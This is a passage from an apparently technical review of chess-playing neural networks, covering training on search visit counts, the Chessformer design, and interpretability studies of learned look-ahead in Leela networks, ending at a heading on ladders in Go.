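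Ruoss and colleagues conclude that they distilled an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm into a transformer. Their evidence supports only the claim that the network approximates the algorithm's results, because none of their tests depends on how the network computes its scores.

### Learning from the visits of a tree search

Leela and AlphaZero, whose networks learn from visit counts, use a version of Monte Carlo tree search that follows the move with the highest value of

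Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move before the search, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Unlike the bonus in UCT, this one depends on P. Suppose c is 1.5 and the position has had 100 visits. A move with a probability of 0.4 and 40 visits gets a bonus of about 0.15, while a move with a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits gets 0.3. The search therefore returns to rarely visited moves as long as the network gives them a reasonable probability.

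If π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the policy network's probability for it, the training loss is the cross-entropy

−Σ π(a) log p(a),

which is lowest when p equals π. If three moves received 60%, 35% and 5% of the visits, a network that reproduces those shares has a loss of 0.82. A network that gives the first move 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 1.85, although it picks the same move. The loss thus penalises a network for dismissing any move that the search took seriously.

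A network trained this way often ranks the correct move highly even when it chooses a wrong one. Miłosz and colleagues examined 6,840 puzzle positions in which a released Leela network chose a wrong move. In 71% of them, the correct move was its second choice.

Miłosz and colleagues also argue that visit counts are only a noisy indication of the move most likely to win when a player can't search. The training positions also come from games between players that did search, so a player without search reaches positions unlike those it trained on, as in the Atari experiments. To correct for both problems, they trained the Leela network for another 2,000 steps on games that it played against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point and the best version gained about 17 Elo points, which is a small part of what a tree search adds.

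### Chessformer and the strength of the teacher

Miłosz and colleagues call this released network the strongest of the searchless players. It uses the Chessformer design. Monroe and colleagues trained its largest version, with 191 million parameters, on games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move. They kept only games played after that network's strength had levelled off.

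In a tournament on the same rating scale as the ChessBench networks, Chessformer was rated 2374 when it played its policy's top move and 2466 when it used its value estimates to compare the positions after each legal move. The largest ChessBench network was rated 2299. The policy version of Chessformer needed one forward pass per turn and about 1/56 of that network's computation. It solved 93.5% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than the ChessBench network's 94.2% in this evaluation, and the value version solved 97.2%.

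Part of the improvement came from the network's design. The ChessBench transformer receives the squares as a line of text, which puts opposite corners of the board as far apart as possible, even though a bishop can travel between them in one move. Chessformer learns biases that direct attention between squares according to how pieces move and what is on the board. In networks with about 4 million parameters, these biases added 83 Elo points over a standard encoding of the squares' positions.

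Monroe and colleagues also report that, in initial experiments, students trained on games by convolutional networks became virtually as strong as those trained on games by other Chessformers. They give no figures for this result. They infer that the strength of the teacher's search matters far more than the network guiding it, but the comparison as described varied the network, so it doesn't measure the effect of a stronger search.

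Other evidence on that effect is mixed. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 500 milliseconds per label instead of 50, the small student solved 83.3% of puzzles instead of 84.0%, perhaps because it was too small to learn from the better labels. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found that the amount of search mattered in a system that learned from its own games. Braun tried to save computation by searching less in positions where a short search was expected to agree with a long one. The average amount of search stayed about the same, but the resulting players were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. One possible explanation is that a short search mostly repeats the network's initial prediction, so the network learns little from the visit counts.

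### What a player loses without search

Braun also measured one network's strength with several amounts of search. The small convolutional network has 6.32 million parameters and learned chess from self-play in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. The ratings come from 100-game matches against an older version of Stockfish and aren't comparable with the ChessBench ratings.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
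|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

With the same weights, search added 1,593 points, half of them from the first 100 searches. These figures are approximate, as the searchless player was rated 1,717 and the player with 100 searches 2,328 in matches against a different setting of Stockfish. The searchless player also used only the policy network, while search used the value network too, so some of the gain from the first 100 searches may come from adding the value network. In the ChessBench tournament, AlphaZero's value network was 215 points stronger than its policy network, and Leela's was 126 points stronger. Adding 400 simulations gave AlphaZero another 478 points and Leela another 440.

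Training on visit counts therefore doesn't make the search redundant, even though the network learns to predict what the search will favour. One reason is that a longer search can choose a different move. In an earlier experiment by Braun, searches with 600 and 10,000 visits chose the same move in only 72.4% of positions. A network that predicted the shorter search perfectly would still miss many of the longer one's choices.

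Search doesn't make up for a weak network either. Braun trained a student with about 470,000 parameters on positions and search results from the larger system's games. With 100,000 searches per move, the student reached a rating of 2,873, lower than the larger network's rating with 1,000 searches. Monroe and colleagues also found that replacing Leela's convolutional network with Chessformer raised the complete engine's rating by 105 to 112 points at each of three time limits.

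The loss is clearest in positions that require a long forced sequence. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Leela network without search on forced mates of different lengths. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates are harder partly because the network has to get more moves right. But if a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four after the first move, the network would find that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same estimate for mates in three is 94%.

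This decline would be expected in a network that looks ahead a limited distance, but also in one that relies on patterns, because long mates are rarer and more varied than short ones. The gap between searchless and searching play is similarly ambiguous. A network that compared a few short lines internally would still benefit from a program that examined thousands of longer ones.

### Training on future moves

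None of the labels described so far includes a move after the current one. Some researchers have tried to supply that information or to replace tree search with a simpler fixed procedure. Miłosz and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Jiacheng Ye and colleagues built an implicit search into a diffusion model, which produces its output by repeatedly refining a noisy draft. Andrew Hamara and colleagues trained a network to place positions in an abstract space according to their value, and their player navigates this space to choose moves.

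Braun's network received a mild version of this training. It had to predict the visit shares for the next position in the game as well as the current one. Braun removed this extra output before play, so any benefit had to come from its effect on the shared layers during training. No long experiment compared the network with one trained without the extra output, so its effect on playing strength is unknown.

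Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, made a more direct comparison, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version to output the best move immediately and another to write out the best line for four to six half-moves, followed by the expected change in the engine's score. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

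The two versions ended up about equally strong, but the one trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose, while the one trained on whole lines wrote reasoning consistent with its choice. Because both versions could generate text before answering, the result doesn't show whether training on whole lines would help a network that has to choose a move in one forward pass.

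## Evidence of look-ahead in Leela's chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal state of a Leela Chess Zero network as it solved puzzles, because playing strength can't show whether a searchless network looks ahead. They found that in some positions the network represents specific later moves and uses them to choose its current move.

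### A token for every square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of its 64 tokens represents a square of the chessboard and has its own list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Attention can carry information between any two squares. After the last layer, the network computes a move's score from only two of these lists, one for the square the piece leaves (the source square) and one for the square it lands on (the target square). Any information that raises the score of knight to g6 must therefore reach g6 or the knight's current square by the last layer.

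Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for a plan there.

The Leela team trained the network on the visit counts of searches guided by an earlier network. Its original input also included previous positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further to play without this history, so that they could change a position without inventing a history for it. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

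The network, whose full name is T82-768x15x24h, is a 15-layer transformer, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) write in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Jenner and colleagues ran experiments on its attention heads, and Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) names a different network, T78, as the project's strongest convolutional one. Ruoss and colleagues also took their Leela results from a T82 network, but they describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. The mistake probably comes from the project's download page, Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, which lists transformers under the headings "Filters" and "Blocks", terms from the older convolutional design. The Leela team had not yet published T82's architecture when Ruoss and colleagues wrote their description.

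The Leela policy network that scored 2292 in the ChessBench tournament was therefore the one Jenner and colleagues studied, or a version of it from another point in training. Sandmann and colleagues measured 2268 for their copy in a separate tournament on the same rating scale. Both are close to the largest ChessBench network's 2299. Because the ChessBench network has a similar design and strength, Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead, but they did not test this.

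### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, the researchers used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters and dropped any puzzle where this weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also required the main network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. The last condition keeps only puzzles with an obvious reply, so that there is a single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed. The researchers chose the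 cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on their results about the network's internals.

For activation patching, each puzzle also needed a second, "corrupted" position that differed slightly from the original. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it lowered the main network's probability for the correct move to less than 10% but hardly changed the weak network's rating of that move. Of these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least.

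Adding an enemy pawn that attacks the knight's landing square would fail this test, because even the weak network would respond to it. The selected changes spoil the winning move for a reason that only the stronger network detects. Patching then traces how information about that reason moves through the stronger network.

### One puzzle through the layers

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The corrupted position differs from the original on h6, which is on the same file as h4.

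For every square and layer, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original position but replaced that square's activations at that layer with those from the corrupted position. In an early layer, replacing h6 had the largest effect on the network's preference for the knight move. This was unavoidable because only h6 differed in the input. In the last layers, replacing g6 had the largest effect, which follows from the network's design because it computes the knight move's score from that square.

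In the middle layers, however, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. The network's design gives h4 no special role in scoring a knight move to g6. The order, from h6 to h4 to g6, would be expected if the network computed whether the rook could give mate on h4 and then used the result to evaluate the knight move.

The same pattern appears across the whole set. The researchers measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where a move with probability p has log odds of log(p / (1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, which exclude the corrupted square and the first move's target. This averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison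 is strict because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was chosen after the effects were measured.

The second move's target square has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The opponent's reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### Heads that carry information between moves

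The network has 24 attention heads in each layer, 360 in all. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that determines how much information each square receives from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 weights in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the connection from h4 to g6. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage does not easily explain the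 effect of removing one. In most puzzles, though, removing the weight made less difference, so the network must have other ways to pass on the information or to find the move.

L12H12 carries information back from a later move to the present one. Looking ahead also requires computing what the later move would achieve, and Jenner and colleagues found heads that seem to help with this. They call these *piece-movement heads* because each connects squares one move apart for a particular piece. By inspecting the tables of weights, they identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The network's input already lists which squares a piece could reach from each square, so the network did not have to discover this geometry.

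To test these heads, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would make that move. If a rook was going to land on h4, they cut the connections from h4 in the rook heads, except the one to the rook's present square. The network could then still represent the move but would have difficulty computing its effects. They used only puzzles whose lines continue after the third move, so that there were later effects to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the connections from a random square, had little effect.

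These heads also have simpler uses, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other, and they can make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero describes a head in a later network that marks the squares each enemy piece can move to. In one position, the head connected f6 with a knight on d4, although a knight can't make that move. The head seems to connect a square with any knight or bishop that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away, whether or not that piece can make the move. So even where the network computes the effects of future moves, it may use heuristics that are usually but not always right.

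### Reading the third move

The connection in L12H12 also suggested a design for a probe. If t₁ is the first move's target square and h_y is the list of numbers for square y, the probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on y as

P(y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c),

where U, V and c are learned. The probe thus compares every square with the first move's target, much as an attention head does. Jenner and colleagues trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It was most accurate after layer 12, where it found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. A second probe of the same form predicts which piece will move there.

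The random network shows that the probe can't infer the answer from an arbitrary encoding of the board. But a trained network encodes threats and weak squares in the current position, and a probe might combine these to guess the next move well. The patching results make this explanation less likely, because they show that the network's choice depends on the same squares.

In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would not support claims about the network's mechanism. Subtracting the probe's direction from the internal state often spoiled the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size. Bush and colleagues used a probe to make the Sokoban network choose different moves, but Jenner's team had no equivalent experiment.

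### How far the result extends

All 22,500 puzzles have an obvious reply, and the network solves all of them. Jenner and colleagues explain that they needed solved puzzles because their methods test for one known line. If the network chose a wrong move, it might have been looking ahead along any one of many wrong lines. The results show that the network can use look-ahead, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game or whether its mistakes come from looking ahead badly.

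The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Nearly all the measured effects are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles. In those puzzles, removing L12H12's single weight has less effect than removing all its other weights, so the clearest finding about that head applies mainly to sacrifices.

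Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles showed none, even after all the filtering. The researchers could explain many of these cases individually, but Jenner accepted that such explanations might not convince a reader. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics determine the move in many positions anyway.

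The paper establishes look-ahead along one line. It doesn't test whether the network compares that line with others, which internal search would require. Jenner said in the interview that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for a broader claim. The experiments don't show whether the network starts from a promising checkmate and looks for a move that prepares it, or takes each possible move and looks for good continuations.

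The team informally tested for branching on a few positions with two first moves that each led to mate. Interfering with one move left the network's estimate of its winning chances high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. A network would behave this way if it took the higher of two values, as minimax does at the player's own turn. But the researchers found no easy way to collect many such positions and never published the test.

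### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs of later moves and alternative lines in the same network. Cruz labeled each puzzle's line by the squares on which its moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The knight puzzle is a "112" because Black captures on g6 and the rook goes to h4. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares are different, and in a "122" puzzle, the player's third move lands where the opponent has just moved.

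The third move's target square matters most in 112 puzzles, less in 123 puzzles and least in 122 puzzles. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move's target square. Its effect is strong if the opponent has just captured on the third move's square and the player then moves elsewhere (11223), moderate if the last three squares all differ (11234) and weak if the fifth move recaptures (11233). L12H12 also follows this pattern, and in some longer puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. However, the pattern has exceptions, and L12H12 does not behave as Cruz predicted in 12334 puzzles.

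L12H12 is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, plays a similar role in lines that don't. The network thus seems to have several mechanisms for particular tactical patterns, whereas Monte Carlo tree search applies one procedure to every position.

Cruz reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's turn as a move, so the seventh is the player's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak: patching its square has a small effect, and a probe identifies the square only slightly more often than on a random network. The released Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested solved 58% of mates in five, which end on the ninth move. If its look-ahead has a similar range, it must often find the start of a mate without representing the end.

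### Two lines at once

To study alternative moves, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted how each line would continue with high confidence. The lines also had to use different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

When Cruz patched the target square of the first move in one line, B, the network shifted toward the other line, A. This is unsurprising, because the network computes the score of B's first move partly from that square, and the probabilities of all moves must sum to one. Patching the target square of B's third move was more informative. It often made the network more likely to play A's first move, and patching the target square of A's third move often made it more likely to play B's. The attention head L12H12 carried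 information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines.

This is the best published evidence that the network does more than follow one line. The network represents later moves in two lines, and damaging its representation of one line's continuation makes the other line more likely. That comes close to the definition of internal search. The experiment resembles the team's earlier informal test but uses hundreds of puzzles.

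The network already favoured both lines, so the experiment still doesn't show that it can do an important part of search, which is to follow an attractive move, find that it fails and reject it for that reason. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues traced such a rejection to the wall that caused it. Patching also replaces everything stored on a square, not just an estimate of how good the line is. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles, and some of the groups Cruz analysed had only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz concludes that these methods cannot determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

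Attention head L12H12 often connects the squares of the winning line even when the network plays a different move. So the network can represent a good continuation without playing it. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of such cases.

### Separate pathways for different moves

Patching squares and heads shows where information is but reveals little about its content. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that content throughout BT4, a later and larger Leela network that also has 15 layers and a token for each square.

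Each number in a network's internal state usually contributes to many unrelated computations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained replacement layers that reproduce the original layers' outputs using a small number of features at a time. For the parts of the network that process each square separately, the replacement computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E) and ŷ = W_D z + b_D,

where x is the original layer's input, ŷ is the imitation of its output, and the W and b terms are learned. TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 values and sets the rest to zero. The remaining values are the active features. A similar replacement breaks attention into features that each carry one kind of information between squares.

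Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as one that is active exactly on the squares of the player's own pawns, but others are harder to describe. The researchers interpret one feature as a threat of mate by the enemy queen, but only 67% of its activations fit their rule for such threats, and it was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. The replacements are also imperfect. Some explain little more than 60% of the variation in the output of the layer they replace, so an account based on these features can miss part of the computation.

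For each candidate move, Lin and colleagues removed the active features one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. The most influential features, and the connections between them, form that move's pathway. The researchers compared the pathways of the network's two most probable moves, using the 100 most influential features of each. On average, the features common to both made up 7.05% of the features in the two pathways, or about 13 of each move's 100. When one move was much more probable than the other, the share fell to 1.63%, and when both moves were by the same piece, it rose to 13.7%. For two random sets of features, the share would be about 0.17%.

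The pathways also had little effect on each other. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The result agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 handles two lines separately.

However, a network could have separate pathways without looking ahead. The network scores each move from its source and target squares, so a network that scored every move by heuristics could also compute the scores separately. The weak connections between the pathways suggest that the network compares candidate moves mainly at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities. This could still be search if the scores depended on future positions.

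Some pathways do contain future moves. One example comes from a mate in two with the same knight move to g6 and rook move to h4 as in Jenner and colleagues' puzzle. The pathway for the knight move includes a feature for the pawn that guards g6 and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. In the last layer, an attention feature carries information about that attack to g6. These features make the earlier account more specific by indicating what kind of information moves between the two squares, but this is a single example.

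### An undervalued mate in one

Lin and colleagues' most detailed case is a position in which White can mate in one by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare. In a test of 20,000 positions, BT4 solved 99.6% of the mates in one.

The network represents much of what makes the move checkmate. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and features in three layers carry this information from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut those connections, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. When they subtracted twice the contribution of these features, it fell to 0.7%. A black rook on f7 would defend the h7 pawn if a knight on g7 did not block it. A feature for the rook's defence is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers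 copied this feature to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability that the network gave the mating move, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. The probability rose to 91.7% when the researchers took the pawn off the board, and to 90.6% when they left it there but removed the feature that registers it.

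Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which favours a cautious move over an attack. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the pawn matters. Suppressing a feature linked to the queen's safety raised the probability of the mating move by less than four percentage points. Removing the pawn feature raised it by more than 60 points, so most of the pawn's influence must come through something other than the queen-safety feature.

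In this position, the network's preference depends on whether there is a pawn on g2, even though the best move is checkmate either way. A search only one move deep would give the mate the highest possible value in both cases.

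## Where game-playing networks depart from the search they imitate

The chess network BT4 undervalued a mate in one although it represented much of what made the move checkmate. Mistakes like this can help distinguish between explanations that all fit correct play. The network may look ahead badly, look ahead well but choose its move for other reasons, or have no general way of working out consequences. All three can produce the same wrong move, but each predicts different internal states and different kinds of positions that the network will find difficult.

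### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues read a choice of move from each of the 15 layers of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They adapted the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to an intermediate state. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the later rescaling steps, and let the output stage compute move probabilities. They then had the resulting versions of the network play against one another.

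| Layer from which the move is read | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until layer 11, and then rises steeply. The favoured moves also change. In one mate-in-two position, the input alone favours queen moves, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. Only the complete network chooses the winning knight sacrifice. The probabilities are about equally spread out at every layer, but the ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers. The network therefore reorders the moves from layer to layer instead of just concentrating probability on an early favourite.

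Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the output stage was trained only on the state after the last layer. An earlier layer may contain the right information in a form, or on a square, that the output stage doesn't use.

### Forgotten puzzles

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gives the winning move the highest probability, but the complete network plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to find puzzles that probably require look-ahead, and obtained 23,601 that the network solves and 8,648 that it forgets. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, given the first move, found the rest of the winning line.

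With so many layers to read from, some would pick the right move by luck. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which transforms each square separately, displaces it.

Forgotten puzzles also show signs of look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier patching experiments on these puzzles, the third move's target square again mattered far more than other squares in the middle and later layers. Changing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as it had in solved ones. A probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The patching and attention effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which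 the researchers attributed to the right move already having a low probability.

This evidence connects the look-ahead to the discarded solution in some cases. The researchers cut the L12H12 weight in the forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move led at layer 13. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the others, the lead must depend partly on other connections or on heuristics that happen to favour the same move.

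In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value network's estimate of the player's chances is also higher after the right move than after the policy network's move. A program comparing just these two moves one step ahead would therefore almost always correct the mistake. The comparison requires two further forward passes, each starting from a position one move later, so it doesn't show that the network had computed the same ranking during the first pass.

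### Safe moves and the final layers

The forgotten solutions are unusually aggressive. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the filtered set, 76.9% of the right moves are checks, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers have a general bias toward safe moves, which helps in ordinary games but hurts in these positions.

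To measure such preferences, they took terms such as king safety from the hand-written evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish. If c(s) is the value of a term in position s, and π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference for that term is

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(s)].

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11 centipawns. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

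The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the mistakes. They computed the direction in the network's internal state that most increases a given preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the state the opposite way. The best intervention reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. It recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings. In the general set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share of all puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

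The intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Together, these percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles in the general set had no earlier solution to recover. Making the network more aggressive helps on puzzles in general because their solutions tend to be aggressive, but it also caused 129 new failures. The experiment therefore supports a preference for safety as one cause of the mistakes, but the recovery rate overstates how many complete solutions that preference had overridden. Although the last layer causes some errors, it adds about 600 Elo points to the network's play.

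In these positions, Leela looks ahead but doesn't search in the full sense, because it represents where the best line leads and then chooses its move based on something else.

### Is the training target at fault?

A network trained on visit counts might play the wrong move because those counts favoured it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the probabilities read from layer 13 had a lower training loss than the final probabilities. Training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the network, which applies a preference learned on common positions to rare ones where the search would have chosen a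 different move.

Miłosz and colleagues instead interpret forgotten puzzles as an example of the mismatch between visit counts and what a player without search needs. The counts come from a player that can search again on every later turn, and a sacrifice that wins for such a player may lose for one that misses the follow-up. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a related problem in AlphaZero. In a game that ends in a tie under perfect play, AlphaZero's policy network played considerably worse alone than with search. The policy had become only good enough for search to find a strong move by averaging over many simulations.

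The test by Sandmann and colleagues is evidence against the idea that a bad target causes forgotten puzzles, because the target in that test is almost always right. Miłosz and colleagues also describe a mismatch between the positions in the training games and the positions that a player without search reaches, and the test result fits better with that explanation.

In the searchless self-play that Miłosz and colleagues used to correct both mismatches, a move from position s to s′ gets the score

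A = [1 − v(s′)] − v(s),

where v is the expected result for the side to move, from 0 to 1. If a player expects 0.55 before a move and the opponent expects 0.30 after it, A is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, and training makes the move more probable. A second term penalises the network for dropping moves that the original network considered reasonable. Without any such penalty, the network's play from the starting position collapsed, and one sequence of four half-moves took up 99.9% of the probability.

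Playing strength improved only slightly. The version with the largest rating gain won 361 of 1,000 games against the original network, drew 318 and lost 321. Tactical gains were clearer in long lines, where accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to about 81%.

Training mostly promoted moves that the network had almost chosen. Of the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network erred, one of the best versions corrected 1,595. It corrected about 41% of those where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, about 4% where that probability was between 5% and 15%, and none of the 390 where it was below 5%. This is what one would expect if the original network often gave the right move some probability, but too little. The method is also limited, because a network that learns from the moves it tries can't learn much about the others.

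The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions alone made the largest tactical gains in the study, from 60.0% to 68.0% on the hardest puzzles, but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network. The researchers attribute its weaker play to its training positions, which were deliberately limited to puzzles and so poorly represent the positions in a game. The result also suggests that a preference for quiet moves survives training because most positions don't contain a winning sacrifice, and a player that looks for one everywhere will lose games.

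### Unusual positions and changed rules

Forgotten puzzles are rare in training but still ordinary chess. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a network on positions further from its training data. They first removed every ChessBench position in which a player had more pieces of a kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the best-move labels for the remaining positions. They tested it on the kinds of position they had removed and on rearranged starting positions, without filtering illegal moves from its output.

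| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

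The network still followed the rules well in the unusual puzzles. Its few illegal moves there all involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield the king. It made this mistake in only 4 of 342 positions with a pinned piece.

The quality of the moves held up in puzzles but declined elsewhere. Some of the decline doesn't point to a flaw in the network. A starting position has many sensible moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's first choice may be nearly as good, and the positions with extra pieces come from later in the game than the familiar ones. These explanations don't apply to the boards full of knights, where White has an overwhelming advantage and the network almost never found Stockfish's move.

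Complete games give a better comparison with search. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against versions of Stockfish weakened to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess, it finished 115 Elo points above level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, it finished 124 points below the same level, although Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Even a badly weakened search program calculates the consequences of its moves from any position, so the shuffle has little effect on its play.

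The network's Lichess ratings were almost the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). The researchers suggest that shuffling the pieces also deprives human opponents of memorised openings and familiar patterns. But ratings in different variants come from different groups of players, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The hardest test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play for this goal, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but came last, 127 points below the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish. A stored table of Stockfish's moves would also struggle with a new goal. The comparison is a little unfair, because Fairy-Stockfish has the new goal programmed in, while the network could only infer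 it from a board without a white king.

These results are consistent with an amortised approximation of search, which gets worse with distance from its training data. But they don't rule out look-ahead, because even a network that represented future positions correctly would have to evaluate them, and it would have learned to do that from ordinary chess. The network was also far weaker than the best ChessBench player, and a stronger network's performance might have dropped less.

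### Ladders in Go

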